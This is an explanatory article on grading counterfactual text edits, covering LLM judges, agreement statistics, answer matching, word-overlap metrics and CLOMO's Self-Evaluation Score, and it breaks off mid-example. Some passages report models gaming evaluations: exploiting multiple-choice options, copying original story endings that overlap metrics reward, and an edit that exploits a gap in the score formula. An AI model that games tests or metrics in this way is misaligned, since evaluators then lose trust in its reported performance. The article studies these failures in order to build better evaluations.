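# Large language models as judges of counterfactual text edits: self-evaluation scores and their agreement with human preference

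## What is a counterfactual text edit, and what does it mean to grade one?

A counterfactual edit is a version of a text changed to meet a stated condition that the original did not meet. For example, a film review might be changed to read as positive, or an argument to rest on a different premise. Researchers use such edits to find out which words a language program's decision depends on, and to make extra training examples for it. Some use them to test reasoning, since a good edit requires some understanding of what would follow if things had been different.

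People wrote the early counterfactual edits by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, which took roughly five minutes per review. Today the generator, meaning the model or person that writes the edit, is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write in response to instructions. Edits are now easy to produce but harder to grade, because there is no single correct edit to compare them with. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers. Of all the places in the text that either worker changed, only about a quarter were changed by both, and in the longest reviews only 16%. Yet the researchers rejected only about 2% of the revisions, which suggests that two people can both edit a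 review properly while changing mostly different words.

### Three settings

In the argument setting, the edit changes an argument so that a different premise supports it. For example, the premise "Most new customers mentioned the sign" supports the argument "Sales at the bakery rose in March, so the new sign must be drawing customers," but the premise "Most new customers mentioned the lower prices" does not. If "the new sign" is changed to "the lower prices," the second premise supports the argument and the first no longer does. *CLOMO* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) built from tasks of this kind.

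The most familiar counterfactual edits are to reviews. The text has a label, here negative or positive, and the edit has to change it. For example, "The acting was wooden, and two hours felt like four" becomes "The acting was superb, and two hours felt like one." Human editors do more than swap adjectives. In the 2019 study, some workers put the reviewer's praise in sarcastic quotation marks, and others changed three stars out of ten to eight.

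With stories, the condition is a new event. A story might read, "Maya planned a picnic. The morning was sunny. She spread a blanket in the park and ate her sandwiches." If the second sentence becomes "It rained all morning", the ending no longer fits. A good edit has her spread the blanket on the living-room floor. It keeps the blanket and the sandwiches because rain gives no reason to change them. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) presents TimeTravel, a dataset of such rewritten stories, and attributes much of the difficulty to working out which later events the new one leaves unchanged.

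### Validity, minimality and coherence

The workers who edited reviews in 2019 had three instructions: make the new label apply, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. Most later work grades the same three properties: validity (whether the edited text meets the stated condition), minimality (how little of the original text the generator changed), and coherence (whether the edited text reads well and is consistent with itself).

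Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, write the task as an optimisation problem:

minimise dist(x, c) subject to f(c) = y′

Here x is the original text, c is the edit, f is the classifier that assigns labels, y′ is the desired label, and dist is a measure of the distance between two texts. Validity is the constraint, so an edit that fails it is not a solution, however small the change. The formula does not include coherence, which the survey lists separately as fluency.

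The bakery and picnic edits meet all the requirements at once, which makes the task look easier than it is. The table below shows several ways of making the earlier film review positive. Closeness is 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text), where edit distance is the number of words to insert, delete or replace. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for minimality.

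| Edited review | Closeness | Valid? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was wooden, and two hours felt like four. | 1.00 | no | yes |
| The acting was superb, and two hours felt like four. | 0.90 | doubtful | strained |
| The acting was superb, and two hours felt like one. | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| The acting was wooden, and two hours felt like four. I loved it. | 0.77 | doubtful | no |
| A joy from start to finish; I would go again. | 0.00 | yes | yes |

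A copy of the original gets a perfect score for minimality but fails the task because the label does not flip. The complete rewrite in the last row is valid and reads well, but it discards the original. Averaging the columns means deciding how much closeness to the original can compensate for a label that did not flip, and the optimisation formula suggests that it cannot compensate at all.

A model can keep to a story's original plot and still fail to account for the new event. Qin and colleagues had people rate rewritten story endings on a three-point scale. One model, trained on human rewrites, scored 2.69 for keeping to the original plot, slightly above the human writers' 2.55, but it scored 1.46 for consistency with the new event, against their 2.52. The researchers suspected that it was copying or paraphrasing the old ending. A grader who checked only the plot would have ranked this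 model above the human writers.

The conflict also shows up when the instructions change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven LLMs to make predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then to alter the description so that their own prediction would flip. With no further instruction, 97% of the edits on the income task were valid. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, validity fell to 36%. Without that request, the models overshot. OpenAI's o3, for example, often pushed a house's price over the threshold by giving it the most floors, bathrooms, bedrooms and floor area that the task allowed. The researchers could find the true minimum by trying every combination of values, because the descriptions were small tables of facts written out as sentences.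 Nobody can do that for a film review, and Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure records closeness to the original and doesn't establish that no smaller edit exists.

How small an edit should be depends on its purpose. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced "loose counterfactuals" with larger changes. As training data for sentiment classifiers, these beat even hand-made minimal edits in some settings. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) found the opposite: across a handful of generators, closer edits tended to accompany better classifiers. That correlation rests on few data points, and the question looks open. A grader should at least know which kind of edit the generator was supposed to write.

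### Flipping a prediction or flipping the truth

A "valid" edit can mean one that changes the classifier's output or one that changes the text's true label. Suppose a classifier has wrongly learned that the word "Oscar" signals praise, so it labels "Even an Oscar winner could not save this dull film" as positive. Changing "an Oscar winner" to "a famous actor" switches the output to negative. This edit is an excellent explanation of the classifier because it exposes the flaw. But the review is negative both before and after the edit, so the edit does not produce a training example with the opposite true label.

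When an edit is meant to explain a model's prediction, the correct way to grade it is to run that model again on the edited text and check the output. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) does this in a loop. A generator proposes an edit, the classifier labels the edited text, and a failed edit goes back to the generator with feedback until the label flips or the attempts run out. When an LLM explains its own prediction, the same LLM has to label the edited text. Mayne and colleagues do this in a new conversation so that the earlier answer cannot influence the later one.

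For training data, the standard is the text's true label, and the classifier's output is only evidence of what that label is. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction explicitly in *Truth or Twist*, and recruited 90 native English speakers to label edits so that they could compare the models' labels with human ones. In one example, an LLM was supposed to change the topic of a news report about the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson from sport to business. In the edited version, Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and his team won in the "National Exchange". A second LLM, asked for the topic, identified both baseball and the stock market and chose business. It is hard to say whether that label is right. Coherence therefore matters for labelling as well as style, because a sufficiently incoherent edit may have no true label for a grader to find.

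In the argument and story settings, an edit is graded against what is true, not against any model's output. An LLM's verdict on whether a premise supports an argument, or whether an ending fits the rain in the story, is an estimate and can be wrong.

### LLM judges and their questions

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and studied it on chatbot answers, which, like counterfactual edits, have no answer key. The prompt contains the text, the criteria and a question, which usually takes one of four forms.

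- **Yes or no.** "Does this premise support this argument?" *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the example of asking whether an article supports a sentence. The answer is easy to count and says nothing about degree.
- **A numerical rating.** The judge places the edit on a scale. Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for marks from 1 to 4 on whether the label had flipped, whether there were unnecessary alterations and whether the text was realistic. In *iFlip*, Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale for other qualities, such as how well an edit explains the classifier's decision.
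- **A choice between two texts.** The judge sees two edits of the same original and picks the better one, or declares a tie.
- **Comparison with a reference.** The judge also sees a model answer, for instance an edit by a human expert, and grades the new edit in its light.

Zheng and colleagues point out that in pairwise comparison the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single ratings may miss small differences and can shift when the judge model changes. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* cites evidence that LLMs agree with people more closely on pairs than on scores. When comparing two edits, though, the judge will pick a winner even if both are invalid, unless the prompt allows for that. References help most where the judge may not know the right answer. But a counterfactual edit can be done well in many ways, so a judge that relies too heavily on a reference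 will mark down good edits that differ from it.

Asking a separate question about each quality does not guarantee that the judge checks each one separately. Nguyen and colleagues describe a task in which the generator had to edit one of two sentences so that the other followed from it. The generator replaced the first sentence with a copy of the second. Any sentence follows from itself, so the edit is technically valid. GPT-4 gave it the top mark on all three scales, including the one for unnecessary changes, even though the edit had replaced the entire original sentence.

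In the strict sense, self-evaluation means a model grading its own output, as in the experiments of Kalyvas and colleagues, where one LLM labels a text, edits it and labels the result. People also use the term loosely for any LLM grading LLM output. *CLOMO*'s Self-Evaluation Score fits the loose sense, because Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade edits by other models and human experts as well as its own. General definitions of an LLM judge tend to cover both cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes a judge as evaluating the outputs of "other (or the same) LLMs".

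### Measuring agreement

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers have people grade some of the same edits and compare the answers. The obvious measure is the share of items on which judge and person agree. It flatters the judge whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose both answer yes or no on the validity of 100 edits:

| | Person: yes | Person: no |
|---|---|---|
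| **Judge: yes** | 60 | 15 |
| **Judge: no** | 15 | 10 |

They agree on 70 of the 100, a raw agreement of 0.70. But each of them says yes 75 times, and two graders who did that at random would often agree by luck. Both would say yes with probability 0.75 × 0.75 and both no with probability 0.25 × 0.25, which adds up to 0.625. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after correcting for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

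κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so 0.20 is poor. A judge that answered yes on every item would match this person on 75 items, five more than the actual judge, but its kappa would be 0.

The same rate of agreement can give a different kappa depending on the mix of yes and no answers. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), an LLM judge decided whether a predicted editing request would lead to the same edit as the user's actual request. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 items, and kappa was 0.86. The judge had accepted 50 of the items and rejected the other 50, so the agreement expected by chance was 50%. If both graders had said yes to 90% of the items, the same 93% agreement would have given a kappa of only about 0.61.

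Human raters also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with humans is best compared with the agreement between human raters, called the human ceiling. The experts who graded edits for *CLOMO* reached a kappa of 0.68 with each other, so a judge that reached 0.60 with them would be doing rather well.

Kappa suits verdicts such as yes and no. For a score that ranks edits, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen good edit above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if the score always ranks the good edit higher and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

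## Why not use multiple-choice questions or word overlap instead?

LLM judges make mistakes, so a grading method that needs no judge would be attractive, and two older ones exist. A multiple-choice test gives the model several finished answers and records whether it picks the right one. An overlap metric measures how much wording the model's edit shares with one written by a person.

In the picnic story, rain replaces the sunny morning. A multiple-choice version might offer three endings: Maya eats her sandwiches in the park, on the living-room floor or on the moon. A model that connects rain with staying indoors will pick the living-room floor. If the same model had to write the ending itself, it might still copy the original ending in the park. Qin and colleagues suspected one of their models of this kind of copying.

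### Recognising an answer and producing one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the difference between multiple-choice and free-response questions. Every question has a set of right answers, usually a large one because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Grading a free response means deciding whether it belongs to that set. Multiple choice avoids this decision by showing one member of the set next to several wrong answers, called distractors, so the grader only has to compare letters. But the model then only has to tell a right answer from wrong ones, which is strictly easier than checking an answer on its own. Anyone who can check a single answer can pass a multiple-choice test by checking each option in turn, while someone who can only pick the best of several options cannot tell whether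 a lone answer is right.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much the options help. They gave 27 LLMs questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without the options. The larger models typically scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before they began to reason. Lucky guesses account for some of that, so the researchers subtract them:

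E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy in free text and k is the number of options. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly in free text and 90% with the options. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know, it would score 70% with the options, so E is the difference, 0.20. Nearly every model scored higher with the options than this kind of guessing would explain. A model could also gain from the options by working out an answer and then picking the closest one, but among reasoning models that explained only about 23% of the questions they got right with the options and wrong without them.

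The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. This is a drawback for grading edits, because graders usually want to know what went wrong.

### Answering without the question

A model can partly solve some multiple-choice tests from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a test of college and professional subjects, it scored 39%, where chance is 25%. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, it scored 83%. One chemistry question shows how this can happen. Nine of its ten options ended in the unit "J/K", and the right answer was 0, with no unit.

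Adding more wrong options did not help. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, partly with wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. This lowers chance accuracy to 10%, but the trained model still scored 41% from the options alone. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23%, and a model that also sees the question may simply answer it, so the 41% does not show that ordinary models use these shortcuts whenever they can.

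LLMs sometimes reason cleverly from the answer options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid the questions from 12 LLMs and read a sample of the reasoning that three of them wrote. On ARC, a test of grade-school science, GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time. Some of the reasoning was shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This was the correct answer to the hidden question, which asked for an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy stopped working.

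More often the models eliminated options that were false in themselves, recalled relevant facts or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw, though they treat a model's written reasoning as soft evidence of how it reached its answer. Whether such success is a flaw matters less for edits, because working out from a list of endings that it must have rained takes real inference but not the skill of rewriting the story.

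Multiple-choice grading costs almost nothing, anyone can repeat it exactly, and no grader can misread an answer or be swayed by fluent prose. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside LLM grading, because a model that does well only under an LLM grader deserves suspicion. Raman and colleagues found multiple choice a good proxy for free-text performance as long as the model did all its reasoning before seeing the options. That is hard to arrange with reasoning models, which start reasoning again once the options appear. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) nevertheless argue that the format needs reform, partly because it is poorly suited to testing generation and subjective tasks. Writing a counterfactual edit is generation, and judging its coherence is partly subjective. *CLOMO* has models write the edited argument instead of picking one.

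### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The model under test is given only the question and writes a free response. A second model, the matcher, compares the response with a reference answer. A response matches if it contains all the information in the reference, in any wording, and numbers must agree to within 1%. The matcher does not have to solve the problem or check whether the reference is right.

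To compare methods, the researchers needed to know which responses were correct. They began with the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because software can check the answers by rule. Qwen2.5-7B generated the responses. The table reports how well each method agrees with the rule-based check, measured by Scott's π. This differs from Cohen's kappa only in estimating chance agreement from the average of the two graders' rates of marking responses correct.

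| Grading method on MATH | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Cloze: the option the model finds likeliest as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Verification: the model must accept the right option and reject every other, one at a time | 0.43 |
| LLM judge without a reference (DeepSeek v3) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek v3) | 0.98 |

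Most of the errors under multiple choice (85%) gave the model credit for problems it had failed in free text. Verification put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often credited the model with solving different problems, so many of the individual verdicts were wrong. The two DeepSeek rows are the most relevant to LLM judges, because the same model went from 0.72 to 0.98 when it had a reference answer to compare with.

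For answers in ordinary language, the researchers used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of them graded about 800 responses per dataset from four LLMs, using reference answers, web searches and calculators. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The methods ranked in the same order as before. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the second human did, LLM judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. In more than 80% of their errors, the strongest judges accepted answers that the humans had rejected.

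The choice of method also changed the model rankings. Among 17 models, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in rank on MMLU-Pro when free responses replaced multiple choice, and WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Several commercial chat models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best of these 2025 models reached only 60%. Answer matching did not cost more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions, and the extra text cost more than most matchers. They often solved the problem first, then went back through the options when none matched their answer.

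The researchers did the human grading themselves and did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague or multiple answers. Still, MATH needed no human grading and gave the same order, so the main result looks reliable for questions with one right answer.

Counterfactual edits have many right answers, so a good ending in which Maya eats under the porch roof would not match a reference ending that takes place in the living room. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases a dataset has to list as many of the right answers as possible, or matching no longer guarantees a correct grade. Their example is a task to draw a network with a certain shortest path between two points. Many networks qualify, and checking the path directly is easier than comparing the drawing with each of them.

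Grading an edit requires the same direct check, in this case whether the ending fits the rain. A judge without a reference has to make this kind of check, and on MATH it was much less accurate than the matcher. A task that is easy to perform can also be hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues point out that producing a right answer becomes easier as the number of right answers grows, while deciding which answers are right can remain hard.

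### Measuring overlap with a human edit

Qin and colleagues avoided multiple choice because they expected that models choosing between two alternatives would exploit biases in the data, while models writing the consequences of an event would have to learn more about how stories work. For their TimeTravel dataset, one group of online workers replaced the second sentence of a five-sentence story with a contrary event. A second group then rewrote the last three sentences with as few changes as possible. This produced 29,849 rewritings, including several for each test story.

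With human rewritings available, a program can score a model's ending by its similarity to them. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "She spread a blanket on the living-room floor and ate her sandwiches," the original ending, "She spread a blanket in the park and ate her sandwiches," shares nine words with it in order. The texts have 12 and 11 words, so a common form of the score is 2 × 9 / (12 + 11) = 0.78. A different ending that suits the rain, "She laid the blanket out in the kitchen and had her sandwiches there," scores only 0.48, so ROUGE-L ranks the unchanged ending, which is wrong, above a correct edit in different words.

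Other metrics compare meanings. A neural network turns words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for words used in similar ways. Word Mover's Similarity measures how far the embeddings of one text's words must move to match those of the other. BERTScore uses embeddings that also depend on the surrounding sentence. These metrics help with paraphrase, but "park" and "living-room floor" are both places to put a blanket, and a general measure of similarity doesn't show which one makes sense when it rains.

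Qin and colleagues tested the metrics on 800 endings, 300 written by people and 500 by versions of GPT-2, an early language model. They correlated each metric with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Metric | Correlation with fit to the original plot | Correlation with fit to the new event |
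|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Word Mover's Similarity | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The word-overlap metrics correlated quite well with human ratings of how well an ending kept to the plot. Their correlation with ratings of the edit's validity, meaning whether the ending respected the new event, was slightly negative, while BERTScore's was barely positive. The human ratings were noisy, with moderate agreement between raters, which would weaken any correlation. The negative values probably also partly reflect the sample, since some of these models tended to stay close to the original ending. But a metric for edits has to catch that failure. The model that beat people at keeping to the plot but fitted the new event poorly had the highest BLEU-4 score, 80.1, compared with 65.1 for people. Its BERTScore was also slightly higher than theirs.

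A year later, *Back to the Future* (2020) confirmed the suspicion about copying. It introduced DeLorean, a method that repeatedly adjusts a story's new ending to bring it closer to the original while keeping it a natural continuation of the new event. One baseline was a GPT-2 model that Qin and colleagues had trained to reconstruct original endings. Human annotators found that it copied the old ending word for word in 84% of cases. BLEU-4 still ranked this model above human writers, with scores of 75.9 for the model, 64.9 for human endings and 21.4 for DeLorean. People rated the coherence of its endings with the new event at 1.23, compared with 1.66 for DeLorean's.

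### A separate term for the counterfactual

The trouble is that a good edit leaves most of the text alone, so most of the overlap comes from words that nobody needed to change. Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, try to remove that part of the score. For any similarity metric M, they define

Δ = M(model's ending, human edit) − M(model's ending, original ending)

Words common to the human edit and the original raise both terms and largely cancel. Δ is positive when the model's ending is closer to the human edit and negative when it is closer to the original. An ending unrelated to either would get a Δ near zero, which is better than a copy gets, so the researchers also report an adjusted score that adds the ordinary similarity back:

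adjusted score = M(model's ending, human edit) + Δ

They then trained a small model directly on scores of this kind, using BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to one text given another.

The extra term in the adjusted score changes how the systems compare. On TimeTravel, a small model with conventional training had a ROUGE-L of 60.9, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, shown one similar example, had 50.7. Their adjusted scores were much closer, at 45.3 and 43.9, because much of the small model's lead had come from staying close to the original ending. Every system's adjusted ROUGE-L was lower than its ordinary one, which means that on average they all wrote endings closer to the original than to the human edit.

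One example shows why ordinary word overlap needs correcting. In the original story, Julie scores the winning goal, and in the new event she is watching from the stands. GPT-4o, given a similar example, wrote an ending in which Ashley still passes "her" the ball, but the shot goes wide and the game ends in a tie. This ending had a ROUGE-L score of 66.7. The model trained with the new objective wrote that the team won while Julie cheered from the stands, which fits the new event but scored lower, at 62.7.

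Girard and Piccardi did not check the new score against human ratings, so it is unclear how well it follows people's judgement. It also still depends on the wording of the reference, as the picnic endings show when M is ROUGE-L:

| Ending | Similarity to human edit | Similarity to original | Δ | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human edit (living-room floor) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
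| Copy of the original (park) | 0.78 | 1.00 | −0.22 | 0.57 |
| Another correct edit (kitchen) | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.10 | 0.38 |

Δ improves on plain ROUGE-L by ranking the kitchen ending above the copy, but the adjusted score ranks the copy first again. More references would help only if one of them resembled the kitchen ending. To accept that ending without a similar reference, a grader has to work out that people can eat in a kitchen when it rains. That requires a person, a model trained to judge stories or an LLM judge.

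## How does the Self-Evaluation Score work?

The Self-Evaluation Score (SES) is one way to have an LLM judge check an edit without a reference. The judge answers three yes/no questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score of 1, 0 or −1. Huang and colleagues designed it for CLOMO (Counterfactual Logical Modification).

### The task

Each CLOMO item consists of an argument *a*, two premises *p1* and *p2*, and a logical relation *r*. Premise *p1* has this relation to the argument, but *p2* does not. The generator has to rewrite the argument as *a′* so that *p2* has the relation to it and *p1* no longer does. The premises and the relation stay the same, and the instructions forbid adding statements.

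The table illustrates CLOMO's four relations with the argument "Sales at the bakery rose in March, so the new sign must be drawing customers." The definitions follow *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the dataset that supplied CLOMO's arguments.

| Relation | Meaning | Example premise | Share of CLOMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary assumption | The argument does not work unless the premise is true | Some of the new customers had seen the sign. | 38.5% |
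| Sufficient assumption | Adding the premise makes the argument logically valid | Sales at the bakery rise only when a new sign is drawing customers. | 6.6% |
| Strengthen | The premise supports the argument | Most new customers mentioned the sign. | 18.7% |
| Weaken | The premise counts against the argument | The bakery also cut its prices in March. | 36.2% |

The two kinds of assumption are easy to confuse. The premise that some new customers saw the sign is necessary, because the sign could not have drawn them in otherwise. But it does very little to prove that the sign drew them in, since people can see a sign and come for the bread.

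According to the argument in one CLOMO item, the UN charter gave the five nations that were then the major powers a permanent and exclusive veto in the Security Council. They received it because the burden of keeping the peace would fall on the world's major powers, and no nation should have to enforce a decision it found repugnant. Premise *p1* is that no other nation would become a major power. Premise *p2* is that decisions reached by a majority of nations would be biased in favour of one or more major powers. CLOMO labels the relation "sufficient assumption".

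GPT-4 rewrote only the reason for the veto, so that the five nations got it because majority decisions could be biased in favour of a major power, "thus ensuring their support in enforcing these decisions". A human expert kept more of the original but changed it so that the burden of keeping the peace fell on "the five major powers" and the council's decisions would not be biased in favour of any of them. Huang and colleagues present GPT-4's edit as a success.

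### From exam questions to editing tasks

ReClor contains 6,138 logical reasoning problems. About 91% come from actual LSAT and GMAT exams, the American admission tests for law and business schools, and the rest come from practice exams. Each problem has a passage, a question and four answer options. The originals had five, but Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random. They sorted the problems in the test set into 17 types, and the four types that CLOMO uses make up about 35% of that set.

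To turn a question into a CLOMO item, Huang and colleagues kept the passage as the argument and the correct option as *p1*. An expert annotator then chose one of the wrong options as *p2* and rewrote the passage to suit it. The annotator could delete, add or replace as much text as necessary but had to keep the division into numbered statements. Huang and colleagues released 1,000 items, with 600 for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing. SES does not use the human rewrite, though a model can train on it.

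Annotators also checked the items in three phases, judging the same three pairs that SES uses: *p1* with the original argument, *p2* with the original argument, and *p2* with the edited argument. They did not judge *p1* with the edited argument, so an expert's edit could pass the checks even if *p1* still had the relation to that argument.

Exam questions are a good source of difficult arguments, but their wrong options are designed to tempt people. The *p2* of the UN item was the most popular wrong answer to the original question on two test-preparation sites, chosen by 9% of users in 7Sage's *LSAT 101* and 16% in LSAT Lab's *PT101 · S2 · Q17 After the Second World War, the*. An exam also asks for the best option. Yu and colleagues describe the correct one as "right/most suitable", so a wrong option could still strengthen or weaken the argument a little. A yes/no question about that option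 alone gives no other options to compare it with.

### Three questions and a formula

For each edit, the judge receives three separate prompts with the same wording. Each one tells the judge that it is an expert in logic, defines the relation, presents one argument and one premise, and asks whether the premise bears the relation to the argument. The judge has to think step by step and then answer yes or no. The three questions are:

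- Does *p1* bear the relation to the original argument? The answer should be yes.
- Does *p2* bear the relation to the edited argument? The answer should be yes.
- Does *p2* bear the relation to the original argument? The answer should be no.

Huang and colleagues reasoned that LLMs have had a great deal of training on simple classification questions like these, so a judge should answer them more reliably than one broad question about the quality of an edit. They first express the three conditions as probabilities, which should approach 1, 1 and 0, and then simplify each to a yes or a no. Writing c(r|p,a) for the judge's answer about premise *p* and argument *a*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is

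s = c(r|p1,a) × c(r|p2,a′) − c(r|p2,a) × c(r|p2,a′)

Three yes/no answers can combine in eight ways.

| *p1* with the original | *p2* with the original | *p2* with the edit | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | −1 |
| no | yes | no | 0 |

An item's score, s, is 1 only if the judge reads the original text correctly and the edit succeeds. Otherwise s is 0, which can mean that the edit failed, that the judge misread the original, or both. A system's Self-Evaluation Score (SES) is the average of s over all the test items.

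### Most of the formula is about the original argument

The answer about the edit, c(r|p2,a′), appears in both products, so it can come out as a common factor:

s = c(r|p2,a′) × [c(r|p1,a) − c(r|p2,a)]

The terms in the square brackets concern only text that the generator did not edit. They therefore test the judge, and even before an edit is written, they determine what scores it can receive.

If the judge reads the original as CLOMO intends, the bracket is 1 and the score is the judge's verdict on the edit. If the judge gives the same answer about both premises, the bracket and the score are both 0, whatever the generator writes. If the judge gets both premises the wrong way round, the bracket is −1. An edit that the judge accepts then scores −1 and one that it rejects scores 0, so the generator gets a higher score on that item when its edit is rejected.

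On the UN item, for example, a good judge could make the bracket 0. The argument comes from a December 1997 LSAT. 7Sage classes the question as necessary-assumption, as does the tutor Graeme Blake in *LSAT 101*, but CLOMO classes it as sufficient-assumption. The exam question asks what the reasoning "assumes", which may explain the mix-up.

Premise *p1* is certainly necessary, because another nation that became a major power would share the burden of keeping the peace without having a veto. But it is not sufficient. 7Sage points out that the argument must also assume that none of the five will cease to be a major power. In a forum thread, a teacher from the test-preparation company PowerScore explains that the right answer to this question has to be true but doesn't have to prove the conclusion.

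So a careful judge should answer no when asked whether *p1* is a sufficient assumption. It should also answer no about *p2*, which makes the bracket 0 − 0 = 0, and even a perfect edit scores nothing. A judge that confused the two kinds of assumption would answer yes about *p1*, and the edit could then score the point. The test set has only 14 sufficient-assumption items, so one item with this problem can lower the score on that relation by 0.07.

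Another problem is that a tempting wrong option can be defensible. In another item, a country called Baurisia has so far produced all its own grain and meat. People there eat more meat as they grow richer, and producing meat takes a lot of grain. The argument is that incomes will rise and grain harvests will not, so Baurisia will soon import grain. Premise *p2* is that people at all income levels eat roughly the same amount of meat. CLOMO counts *p2* as not weakening the argument. But if income makes little difference to how much meat people eat, rising incomes are a poor reason to expect a grain shortage, so a judge could fairly answer that *p2* weakens the argument.

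The human edit of this item predicts imports of meat instead of grain. Premise *p2* weakens the new prediction by breaking the same link between income and meat. A judge that detects this in the edit will probably detect it in the original too, so the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0 and the expert gets no credit.

### What happens to a copy

Copying is the failure that word-overlap metrics reward, and SES handles it better. Suppose a generator returns the argument unchanged, so that *a′* = *a*. A consistent judge gives the same answer about *p2* both times. Call that answer c. Then

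s = c × [c(r|p1,a) − c]

A copy never scores above 0. If c is 0, its score is 0. If c is 1, its score is c(r|p1,a) − 1, which is either 0 or −1.

Without the subtraction, the score would be c(r|p1,a) × c(r|p2,a′), and a copy of the original argument would earn a point whenever the judge wrongly accepted *p2* for that argument. With the subtraction, however, a generator that made a real improvement also scores nothing on those items. The subtraction also ensures that a judge that always outputs yes gives every system a score of 0.

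The result depends on the judge being consistent, but an LLM that writes out its reasoning can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it answers yes with probability P when given *p1* and the original, and with probability Q when given *p2* and the original, independently each time. A copy then scores Q × (P − Q) on average. With P = 0.9 and Q = 0.2, that is 0.14, so a system that copied every argument would appear to have some skill. Reusing the earlier answer whenever the argument is unchanged would remove this error for exact copies, but not for edits that change only a comma.

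### Conditions the score does not test

The generator must also ensure that *p1* does not have the relation to the edited argument. Testing this would require a fourth answer, c(r|p1,a′), which the formula does not include.

A generator can exploit the gap with very little effort. In the bakery example, *p1* is "Most new customers mentioned the sign," *p2* is "Most new customers mentioned the lower prices," and the relation is strengthen. Consider this edit:

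> Sales at the bakery rose in March, so the new sign **and the lower prices** must be drawing customers.

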